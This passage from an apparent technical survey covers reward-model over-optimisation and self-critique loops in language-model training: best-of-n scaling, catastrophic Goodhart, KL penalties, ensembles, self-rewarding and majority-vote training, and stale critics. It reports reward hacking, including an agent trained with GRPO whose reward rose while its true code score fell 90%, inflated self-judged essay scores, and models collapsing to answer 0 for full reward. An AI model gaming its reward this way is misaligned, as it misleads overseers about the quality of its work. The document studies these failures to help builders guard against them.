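| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 |

In this model, the critic overrates its choice by a growing margin with more samples, but the true score never falls, so the only harm from a poor critic is that it needs more samples. Reddy and Karmakar show that, for large n, a critic with correlation r needs about n^(1/r²) samples to match a perfect critic that has n. With r = 0.5 and n = 16, the formula gives 65,536. They warn that it greatly overstates the number needed when n is this small, and the exact calculation gives fewer than 3,000.

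Ordinary correlation predicts best-of-n results poorly when the scores do not follow this model. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's simulations, a critic with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect critic's result at n = 4,096, while real language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% at n = 32. Best-of-n depends only on how the critic ranks the outputs, especially near the top, but ordinary correlation also depends on the distances between scores. When they used rank correlation instead, their predictions for the real judges had a median error of about 4%.

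### When more selection makes the choice worse

The Gaussian model assumes that the critic's errors are equally large for good and bad outputs. This is often unrealistic, since some wrong answers look excellent and others look absurd.

Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the critic's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. About 50% of the right answers and 31% of the wrong ones score above 1. About 16% of each group score above 2. Only 0.13% of the right answers score above 4, compared with 2.3% of the wrong ones, so an answer scoring above 4 is wrong about 94% of the time. The critic scores a right answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, so picking the higher-scoring of two answers would be better than picking at random. But the highest-scoring of thousands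 of answers would almost always be wrong.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives this failure for critics whose scores follow bell curves. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result and simulate a case where the true score falls even though the critic ranks 82.8% of pairs correctly.

The true score can also stop rising if the critic occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a critic whose score is the true score plus an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true score, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than equally extreme true scores, then outputs above a very high cut-off are on average no better than unselected ones. If the error has a light enough tail and the true score has no upper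 limit, the average true score above the cut-off keeps rising as the cut-off rises.

When the critic's huge errors are extremely rare, an output usually needs both real quality and a moderate error in its favour to get an extreme score. When huge errors are less rare, one is enough, and a bad output is about as likely to benefit from it as a good one. Kwa and colleagues call this second case "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

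Gui and colleagues work out what happens when the true score has an upper limit, as most grades do. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the true score approaches that limit as n grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the limit. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average of unselected outputs. They also simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail weight can be adjusted. With the heaviest tails, the true score had fallen by the time n reached 512. With the lightest, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A builder who sees improvement up to n = 512 therefore cannot assume it will continue.

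The evidence on real critics is fairly reassuring for moderate n. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors have light tails too. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The true score rarely fell, and only in programming tasks. In mathematics, with 256 answers per problem, none of their four reward models showed a statistically clear fall when given both the question and the answer. One model did show a clear fall when given only the answer. Its share of correct choices peaked at n = 4 and was about six percentage points lower by n = 256.

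Selection may also favour outputs unlike those the critic learned from, as Wang and colleagues warn. Reddy and Karmakar demonstrated this with very short programs. Their learned critic was trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task, but it only counted instructions and pairs of instructions, without running the code. The average true score of its choices started at 0.08, peaked near n = 512 and fell back to 0.10 at n = 2,048. A critic that ran the programs reached 0.83. In a larger set of possible programs, the learned critic's results levelled off instead of falling.

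Best-of-n only selects from outputs the agent already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes the agent and can make common the outputs that were very rare before. When Reddy and Karmakar trained an agent with GRPO against a fixed reward model, the reward kept rising while the score from running the code fell by 90%. Good results from best-of-n are therefore weak evidence that a critic is safe to train on.

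### A large reward model in place of the observer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on this problem. Because measuring over-optimisation with people would have required a very large number of human verdicts, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the observer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as critics. They then optimised outputs against each critic, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's scores.

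To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far an agent's behaviour has moved from its starting point. For each output of the new agent, one takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the output has become, and then averages these logarithms. The result is zero if nothing has changed. If an agent used to give a certain answer one time in ten and now always gives it, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, there is a simple formula:

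KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The following curves fitted their results well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The starting agent has a gold score of zero. The coefficient a describes how fast the gold score would rise if nothing else intervened, and b describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both must be fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

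The next table uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to illustrate the curve for best-of-n.

| d | KL | n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Here the best choice is n = 147 samples, but 6 samples already achieve three-quarters of the possible gain. The result with 22,000 samples is no better than with 6, although the critic would score it much higher. A builder who is unsure of the best n loses little by stopping early compared with going far beyond it.

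For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small improvement in b can move it a long way. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of about 7 to about 20.

Larger critics had a smaller *b* under both methods, while *a* hardly changed under reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, though its effect on the coefficients was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, critics of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the critic, but going over the same ones four times did not. A larger agent gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller agent's.

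Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement, so a builder cannot take a KL limit from a best-of-n test and apply it to training.

Results for a single prompt are much less orderly than these averages. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the critic chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With 100, the critic chose an answer about a tornado. It scored this answer far higher than the sponge, but the gold model scored it −0.34. With 30,000, the critic chose an answer about potholes. The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than the sponge, although most people would surely consider the sponge the right answer.

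The example also shows that the experiment is limited because the gold model only stands in for people, and the curves do not include the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their agents were too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately. A stronger agent might do so, and the curves could then no longer hold.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

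Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule linking the amount of training data to the limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The critics had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each test prompt had 8,192 answers from a recent open model.

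In one theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the amount of divergence the builder allows. Increasing K improves the agent until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks making the agent worse.

The peak gold scores in their experiments followed this rule closely. For the smallest critic, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both imply very slow growth. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

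Under this rule, a builder who doubles the number of comparisons can raise the KL budget by about 0.7, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n. The theory does not give the starting budget, which also depends on how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to others, so the builder has to find it by testing. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train an agent or use human preferences.

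### What the proof about hackable proxies rules out

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks even one pair of agents in the opposite order to the true reward. If agents can mix behaviours, every imperfect proxy is hackable by this strict standard, except in trivial cases.

A simplified version of the proof shows why mixtures matter. Suppose the best agent scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on both the proxy and the true reward. A third agent scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. Now build a fourth that behaves like the best agent half the time and like the worst agent the other half, so it scores 0.5 on both. The third agent scores higher than the fourth on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. A suitable mixture can be built whenever an agent's two scores differ, however slightly.

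Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if one considers only nearly optimal agents, or only almost deterministic ones.

The situation is different when the builder chooses from a finite list of agents, such as 20 saved versions from a training run. Skalse and colleagues claimed that every such list has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, provided that the agents don't all behave the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by also requiring that the agents' behaviours don't all lie on one line, as they would if every agent were a mixture of the same two. Even when such a proxy exists, the builder's critic may not be one.

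The theorem rules out a guarantee that more reward always means a better agent. It does not show that training will go wrong, and some misrankings are harmless. For example, Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it matters little if its reward undervalues doing so. The definition also counts even the smallest loss. In practice, a builder must limit either the agent's possible behaviour or the amount of optimisation, and check the trained agent before using it.

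### KL penalties and bounded scores

The usual way to limit optimisation is to subtract from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between its current and starting behaviour. The agent then moves away from its starting behaviour only when this raises the critic's score by more than the penalty.

Gao and colleagues found that this KL penalty worked like early stopping. It let the agent reach a higher critic score at a given KL, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings. The penalty applies to all change, so an agent that starts far from the desired behaviour is penalised for improving as well as for exploiting the critic's errors.

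A KL penalty can also fail completely if the critic's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent writes a certain worthless output once in a million attempts, and the critic gives it a score of one million. If the agent starts writing it once in 10,000 attempts, its average score rises by about 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. The observer would hardly notice the difference, because 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy enough tails, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

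Training may not find such an agent, and when they searched a reward model for extreme scores, they found no sign of this weakness. If an agent produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of more than 13. Best-of-n is less exposed because it cannot make any output more than n times as probable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of rewards, including some with heavy tails.

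Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward prevents this failure, for example by treating every score above 10 as 10. This takes almost no effort, but the agent can no longer learn to distinguish between outputs above the cap. If the cap is too low, the scores hardly vary and training slows down, as the work of Razin and colleagues implies. Capping also doesn't correct ordinary errors below the cap.

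### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping needs some evidence of where the peak lies. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues split a set of labelled outputs in half. They use one half to check whether the highest-scoring outputs are worse than average and, if so, to choose a maximum n. They use the other half to test whether this limit helps. The top of the ranking matters because, with n = 64, almost half of the chosen outputs come from the critic's top 1%.

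The check reliably predicted where a limit would help, about as well as the critic's overall ranking accuracy did. The limit was competitive with soft best-of-n, which gives high-scoring outputs a greater chance of being chosen instead of always choosing the top one. However, someone must label enough outputs from the top of the ranking, and the result applies only up to the number of outputs tested per prompt.

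*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers a rule that uses only the critic's scores, not labels. It assumes that right and wrong answers form separate groups, with right answers scoring higher. The paper leaves cases where wrong answers score higher on average to further work. Builders most need a warning in those cases, so they still need some labels.

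In a loop, the limit on optimisation must apply to all rounds combined. Suppose that in each round the agent writes four outputs per prompt, the critic picks the best, and training makes the agent reproduce the distribution of chosen outputs exactly. Two rounds are then equivalent to choosing the best of 16 outputs from the original agent, and ten rounds to choosing the best of 4¹⁰, or about a million. With the invented coefficients used above, the gold score is 0.64 after one round, peaks at about 1.00 after four and drops to 0.37 after ten. Real training is less exact, but a KL penalty measured from the latest agent in each round also fails to limit the total change. A builder should measure divergence from the original agent, or from the agent on which people last tested the critic. Retraining the critic can extend the limit, but each new version also has a limit.

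### Several critics and conservative scoring

Averaging the scores of several critics, called an ensemble, cancels some of their errors if those errors differ. Suppose each critic has r = 0.6, like the one in the first table, and its score is the true score plus an error independent of the true score. Averaging four such critics with unrelated errors raises r to 0.83, so the expected true score at n = 100 goes from 1.50 to 2.09. If half of each critic's error variance is common to all four, r rises only to 0.69 and the expected true score to 1.73. Adding more critics with the same shared error could not raise r above 0.73.

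Critics trained on the same comparisons, or starting from the same base model, are likely to share many errors. If all four overrate long answers, their average will too. An ensemble is therefore more useful when its members learned from different data or look at different evidence, for example if one reads a program and another runs it. Running four critics takes about four times the computing power of running one of the same size. Gao and colleagues found that larger critics withstand more optimisation, so a builder should compare an ensemble with a single larger critic that uses the same total computing power.

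Conservative scoring lowers an output's score when critics disagree about it. The loop might use the lowest score instead of the average, or subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the spread. Suppose three critics give one answer 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. Conservative scoring protects against outputs that only some of the critics overrate, but not against an error that every critic makes. Critics may also disagree about work that is original and good, so an agent trained this way may learn to produce bland work.

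The recent evidence for ensembles and pessimistic scoring is thinner than the evidence for limiting optimisation. Aouad and colleagues credit both with reducing the harm from over-optimisation, but they rely on earlier studies and tested neither. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A builder can reasonably use an ensemble to get more out of a given amount of optimisation, but should set the limit on optimisation by testing the whole ensemble against the observer's verdicts.

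## When the critic is the same model as the agent

A builder can create a critic by giving the agent a second set of instructions and asking it to assess its own work. This requires no preference data or second model, and the critic may improve as the agent does. But the loop depends on a single model's judgment of what is right, and a mistake in that judgment can affect both the work and its assessment.

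### Why a model can catch its own mistakes

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that produces a wrong pair may therefore detect the error by multiplying the two numbers.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a quantity they call the generation-verification gap. The agent writes many answers to a prompt, the critic scores them, and the loop keeps those with high scores. Then:

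gap = average quality of the answers kept − average quality of all the answers

Suppose an agent answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. Acting as its own critic, it keeps 70 of those answers, 49 of which are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. Because an agent that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

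For a critic that accepts or rejects answers to a single prompt, the definition can be rewritten as:

gap = p(1 − p) × J / (share of answers accepted)

Here p is the share of answers that are right and J is Youden's index. The gap is positive exactly when the critic accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. It is zero when the agent is always right or always wrong, however good the critic is. If training teaches the agent to reproduce the kept answers faithfully, the agent improves by about the size of the gap.

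### Tasks with and without a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored them itself. On two sets of mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before giving a score. Several of the smallest models solved some of the problems but had a zero or negative gap with nearly every scoring method.

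A model can't check an answer against a fact it never learned, and the gap almost disappeared on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.45% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and selecting answers by its own scores changed that accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point.

Sudoku gave a more surprising result, which shows that a task can be easy to check in principle and still too hard for a particular model to check. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished 4 × 4 puzzle by looking for repeated numbers, yet the three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of about zero. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it kept were right. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training texts included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku.

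The gap also shrinks as the loop repeats. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers to school mathematics problems that the models had generated and approved themselves, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for large models as for small ones. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but there were fewer problems it solved at least once in many attempts. One possible reason is that it had failed to recognise rare correct answers and had settled on common wrong ones.

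Newer models can presumably check more kinds of work than these older ones. Before training, a builder can measure the gap for each kind of task, using the outputs and verdicts already collected for testing the critic.

### Errors that both roles share

A positive gap shows that the critic catches some mistakes. It doesn't show that the critic catches every kind.

Suppose an agent that summarises medical trials treats halving the odds of a relapse as halving the risk. If 60% of untreated patients relapse, halving the odds lowers the share to about 43%, not 30%. The agent writes that the drug "halved the risk". The critic makes the same mistake, so it approves the sentence and the loop rewards it. If another summary correctly reports a smaller reduction, the critic may mark it down. For this kind of error J is below zero, and in Rad and colleagues' model wrong answers then come to dominate.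 The critic's average J can still be well above zero, because the critic catches many other mistakes.

A model that critiques its own work is best at catching slips, such as a miscopied digit, which it would probably not repeat. It is bad at catching misconceptions, because it has the same ones as critic and as agent. As training removes the slips, misconceptions make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

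Chen and colleagues call the result a self-confirming loop and point out that it can arise without any attempt to cheat. In one of their examples, a model that is rewarded for agreeing with itself on questions about images can do so perfectly while ignoring the images.

### One model as author and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested self-criticism on essays, whose quality no program can settle. They used 23 personal essays written by people for college applications. One copy of a language model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and giving written advice. Another copy of the same model acted as author and used the advice to rewrite the essay. The two copies repeated this five times, producing six versions of each essay including the original. The model was not trained during the experiment, so only its input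 text changed between rounds.

The judge and the author could each see either one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model. Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to act as the observer and gave them the same rubric as the judge. Three of them graded each essay, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence.

When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores stopped improving and fell in the last round. The gap between the judge's and the humans' scores was statistically significant when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. It was not significant when one saw three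 rounds and the other saw one, even though one of them had more text to read than when both saw one.

The human graders' scores agreed strongly with GPT-3.5's only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept improving. On the rubric's other three criteria (depth, detail and style), the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined.

One published sequence shows how this can happen. A student had written about learning to lead a school choral speaking team. The judge asked for deeper reflection on how the experience shaped the student's leadership, and the author added two general sentences about trust and inspiration, repeating a point the essay had already made. The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The author then returned nearly the same essay, and the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7. A loop that kept the highest-scoring version would partly select for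 such fluctuations.

Pan and colleagues think that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But in their control experiment, another copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays without seeing the history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If sharing a model were enough to inflate scores, this copy's scores should have been inflated too. The shared history seems to have been necessary as well, perhaps because a judge that can see its earlier advice gives credit for following it. They did not test an author and a judge from different models, so their experiment cannot show how much a second model would have helped.

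With GPT-4 the inflation was smaller, and the human scores were rising again in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations out of date, so the size of the effect should not be assumed to hold for current models. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models that also shows a difference between surface and substance. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

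### Ten rounds without outside evidence

A self-revising loop can also stop making important changes. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their own answers ten times. The 144 revision sequences covered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check, such as a calculation or a factual check, at the third round.

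DeVilling measured how much the text changed from one draft to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. Without outside checks, the average fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Claude 3 Haiku. On the arithmetic and programming tasks, accuracy stayed level or declined slightly, so finding the right answers does not explain why the models changed their drafts less.

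After the outside check, change between drafts rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. Chen and colleagues describe this as restoring forward movement, but the measurement doesn't establish that, because a draft can change a lot without getting better and DeVilling does not report accuracy after the check. The study shows that these models ran out of revisions when they had only their own text to work from, but it is weaker evidence that a single check gets a loop improving again.

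An influential study found that models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made right answers worse. Chen and colleagues later reported a broader shift away from unaided self-correction, with almost every new system in their survey basing its critique on something external, such as running code or searching for a source. Unaided self-correction still has some value when the requirements are explicit, for example when a model rereads a letter to check whether it covers all five points in the instructions.

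### Training on the model's own grades

In the experiments with essays and repeated revision, the model's parameters stayed fixed, so its mistakes disappeared with the conversation. Training makes them permanent.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) is the best-known version of this approach. A model answers prompts, grades its own answers and trains on the grades. The improved model can then fill both roles in the next round, so better grading could in principle improve the training, which could in turn improve the grading.

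Song and colleagues cite this work as showing the same rapid levelling-off that they found. They add that such experiments had not distinguished between improvement from selecting better answers and improvement from learning the required answer format. In their own tests, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap in the first round, and the extra gain came entirely from formatting, which can't sustain a self-improvement loop because the gain occurs only once.

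Another weakness of self-grading is generosity. When Song and colleagues asked models to grade their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often, which leaves the agent little to learn from.

### Training on the majority answer

A model can also reward itself without writing a grade, by treating the answer it gives most often as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, using 32 attempts per problem.

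An example shows why this reward helps at first. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, and the model gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 38%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, although the model has learned no new mathematics. Accuracy on the 40 harder questions falls from 20% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

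The model trained by Shafayat and colleagues made large early gains, and at its peak had roughly double its original accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with an answer key. With the third and hardest, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it achieved about 75% of what training with an answer key did.

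On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same moment, the model's self-agreement reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. When all its answers to a problem match, they all earn the maximum reward and every advantage is zero, so the majority vote provides almost no training signal to correct the model.

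*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this collapse. A 3-billion-parameter model was asked how much sucrose a solution needed. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers received full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same pattern of answering 0 and found that three ways of rewarding a model from its own outputs all collapsed on two mathematics datasets.

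Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with results comparable to the version that updated them.
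- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. They could choose these problems without an answer key by looking for large majorities, and the model did not collapse in three passes through them.

The collapse is less likely when there is little to train on. When trained on a test of 30 problems, the model settled on one answer to each and then stopped changing, while its accuracy stayed high. With a constant supply of new problems, giving the same answer to all of them becomes a more rewarding shortcut.

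It is still unclear how much the gains reflect real learning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when such training works, and cites work in which gains came from meaningless rewards or from test problems that had leaked into the training data. Many of the experiments also use models from one family, Qwen2.5, so a builder with a different model may not see the same early gains.

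### Why confident mistakes do the most damage

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the wrong rewards come from. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the most common answer is right, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the loop reinforces the mistake more strongly the more confident the model is in it. For example, if 10 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one and 2 give others, the 10 earn 1 instead of 0 and the 4 earn 0 instead of 1, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If only 6 attempts had agreed on the wrong answer and 5 had been right, 11 rewards would have been wrong.

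Rewarding wrong answers also does more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tan and colleagues showed this by training a small model on arithmetic with artificial errors in the reward. They kept the total amount of error constant and varied the share that came from rewarding wrong answers. The model was less accurate when that share was larger. This supports the advice to look first for tests that are too easy to pass.

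They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO problems with several kinds of reward. The table gives the results on six mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| The model's verdicts as a judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
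| The model's confidence | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Two copies of the model voting together | 37.5 | 52.8 |

Training on its own verdicts roughly halved the model's accuracy. A larger model would probably judge better, but the result shows that self-grading can be much worse than not training.

The last column shows that every method without an answer key made the model less likely to find the right answer at least once in eight attempts, a loss that average accuracy hides. Like the models that Song and colleagues trained, this one became more consistent but lost some of its rarer correct answers. This matters in a loop with many rounds because an agent can only learn from answers it still produces.

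### Changing what the critic sees

The simplest remedy is to start the critic with a fresh context that includes the task, the rubric and the latest draft, but not its earlier advice or the author's previous attempts. The results with GPT-3.5 support this, and it is easy to try with a newer model. However, a fresh context can't remove a misconception that the model has in every conversation.

A builder can also vary the question. The paper on Co-rewarding describes a version that rewords each problem and uses the majority answer to one wording to reward answers to the other. An answer that depends on a quirk of the wording is then less likely to be rewarded. This method usually worked better than majority voting on the original problems, the reworded ones or both together, so the benefit came from using one wording to reward answers to the other and not just from having more problems. But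 a model that misunderstands odds and risk will still misunderstand them when the problem is reworded.

Asking the same model to check in several ways helps a little. Song and colleagues had models judge answers with a direct verdict of correct or incorrect, a yes-or-no decision after written reasoning, and a score after written reasoning. The three methods often disagreed. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each method alone had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points.

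Using a frozen copy of the model as the critic, as Shafayat and colleagues did with their majority answers, prevents the agent's training from changing the critic. The frozen critic keeps all its original errors, but they do not grow with each round. It may become less useful as the agent changes.

### Using a different model

Tan and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different problems and pooled their answers to decide the rewards. Each copy wrote 8 of the 16 attempts, so the total number of attempts stayed the same. When the copies disagreed, the method relied less on the majority and gave some credit to other answers. Average accuracy reached 37.5%, which was 2.2 points above the best alternative that didn't use an answer key and 1.4 points below training with an answer key. Removing the second copy hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method, so even a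 modest difference between two closely related models helped.

A critic from another developer might differ more from the agent, but it might also be weaker. When Song and colleagues used one model to check another, the gap grew with the critic's capability and shrank with the agent's, because a better agent's mistakes are harder to spot. A small critic checking a large agent did not always have a positive gap. These tests compared models by capability, not by how different their errors were.

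Both properties matter, but a model that is better on one can be worse on the other. Suppose an agent is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, and a critic objects whenever its own answer differs from the agent's. Model A is also wrong on 200 questions. On 120 of them it gives the same wrong answer as the agent, and the other 80 are questions the agent gets right. Model B is wrong on 250 questions. On only 50 of them it gives the same wrong answer as the agent, and the other 200 are questions the agent gets right.

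| Critic | Agent's mistakes caught | Right answers wrongly faulted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0.30 |
| Model B | 150 of 200 (75%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 0.50 |

Model B knows less and raises more false complaints, but it is the better critic for this agent.

Using a different model as the critic, even one from another developer, does not guarantee different errors, because models learn from overlapping collections of text and developers often train them in similar ways. Ho and colleagues tested twelve models from several developers on research proposals, and all twelve were too lenient on average under ordinary instructions. Adding a second model may therefore leave a shared bias in place, though the result does not show how often the models approved the same bad proposals.

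A builder can test whether a critic shares the agent's misconceptions. The observer marks a few hundred flawed outputs from the agent, and each candidate critic assesses them. The builder then repeats the test with flawed outputs of similar difficulty from unrelated models. If a critic misses 50% of the agent's flaws but only 30% of the others, it probably shares some of the agent's misconceptions. Replacing one candidate with another will not help with flaws that they all miss, so those should go to a person, or to a program if one can check them.

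## Updating the critic as the agent improves

A fixed critic that catches most of an agent's mistakes may miss most of them after the agent trains for a few more rounds, because the agent stops making the mistakes the critic catches and makes different ones. This is called critic staleness. Training the critic along with the agent keeps the two matched, and experiments from 2026 suggest that this helps, but the critic's feedback may still differ from what the observer wants.

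### How a critic goes stale

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent with a search tool that must find the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev taught. An untrained agent may guess a year without searching, and a critic that checks whether the agent searched will catch this. After some training the agent always searches, so every attempt passes the check, including those that fail because the agent looks up the wrong person, repeats a search or answers too early.

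A critic becomes stale when the agent's flaws change. This differs from the base-rate effect, in which a critic's complaints become less reliable because flaws become rarer. A stale critic may repeat advice that the agent already follows, or give general advice when the agent needs feedback on which step went wrong. It may also steer the agent away from a method that now works.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the kinds of errors an agent makes change during training. They ran saved versions of an agent from early, middle and late training on the same test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and the researchers plotted the diagnoses so that similar ones lay close together. On a shopping task and a search task, the late failures clustered in different places from the early ones. On household and science tasks, the phases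 overlapped more, though the densest areas still moved. The plots suggest that training changes which errors are common as well as how many there are, but plots of this kind can distort distances, and these do not measure how much the errors changed.

### Training the critic and the agent together

Li and colleagues' method, ECHO, updates both models at every training step:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the task's official scoring program gives the attempt a score between 0 and 1.
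2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The agent makes eight new attempts, each with a different critique added to the task.
4. The scoring program scores the new attempts.
5. GRPO makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable for the agent, and the critiques that led to them more probable for the critic.

The critic's reward depends on the scores before and after the critique:

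reward = ln((1 − score before + 0.1) / (1 − score after + 0.1))

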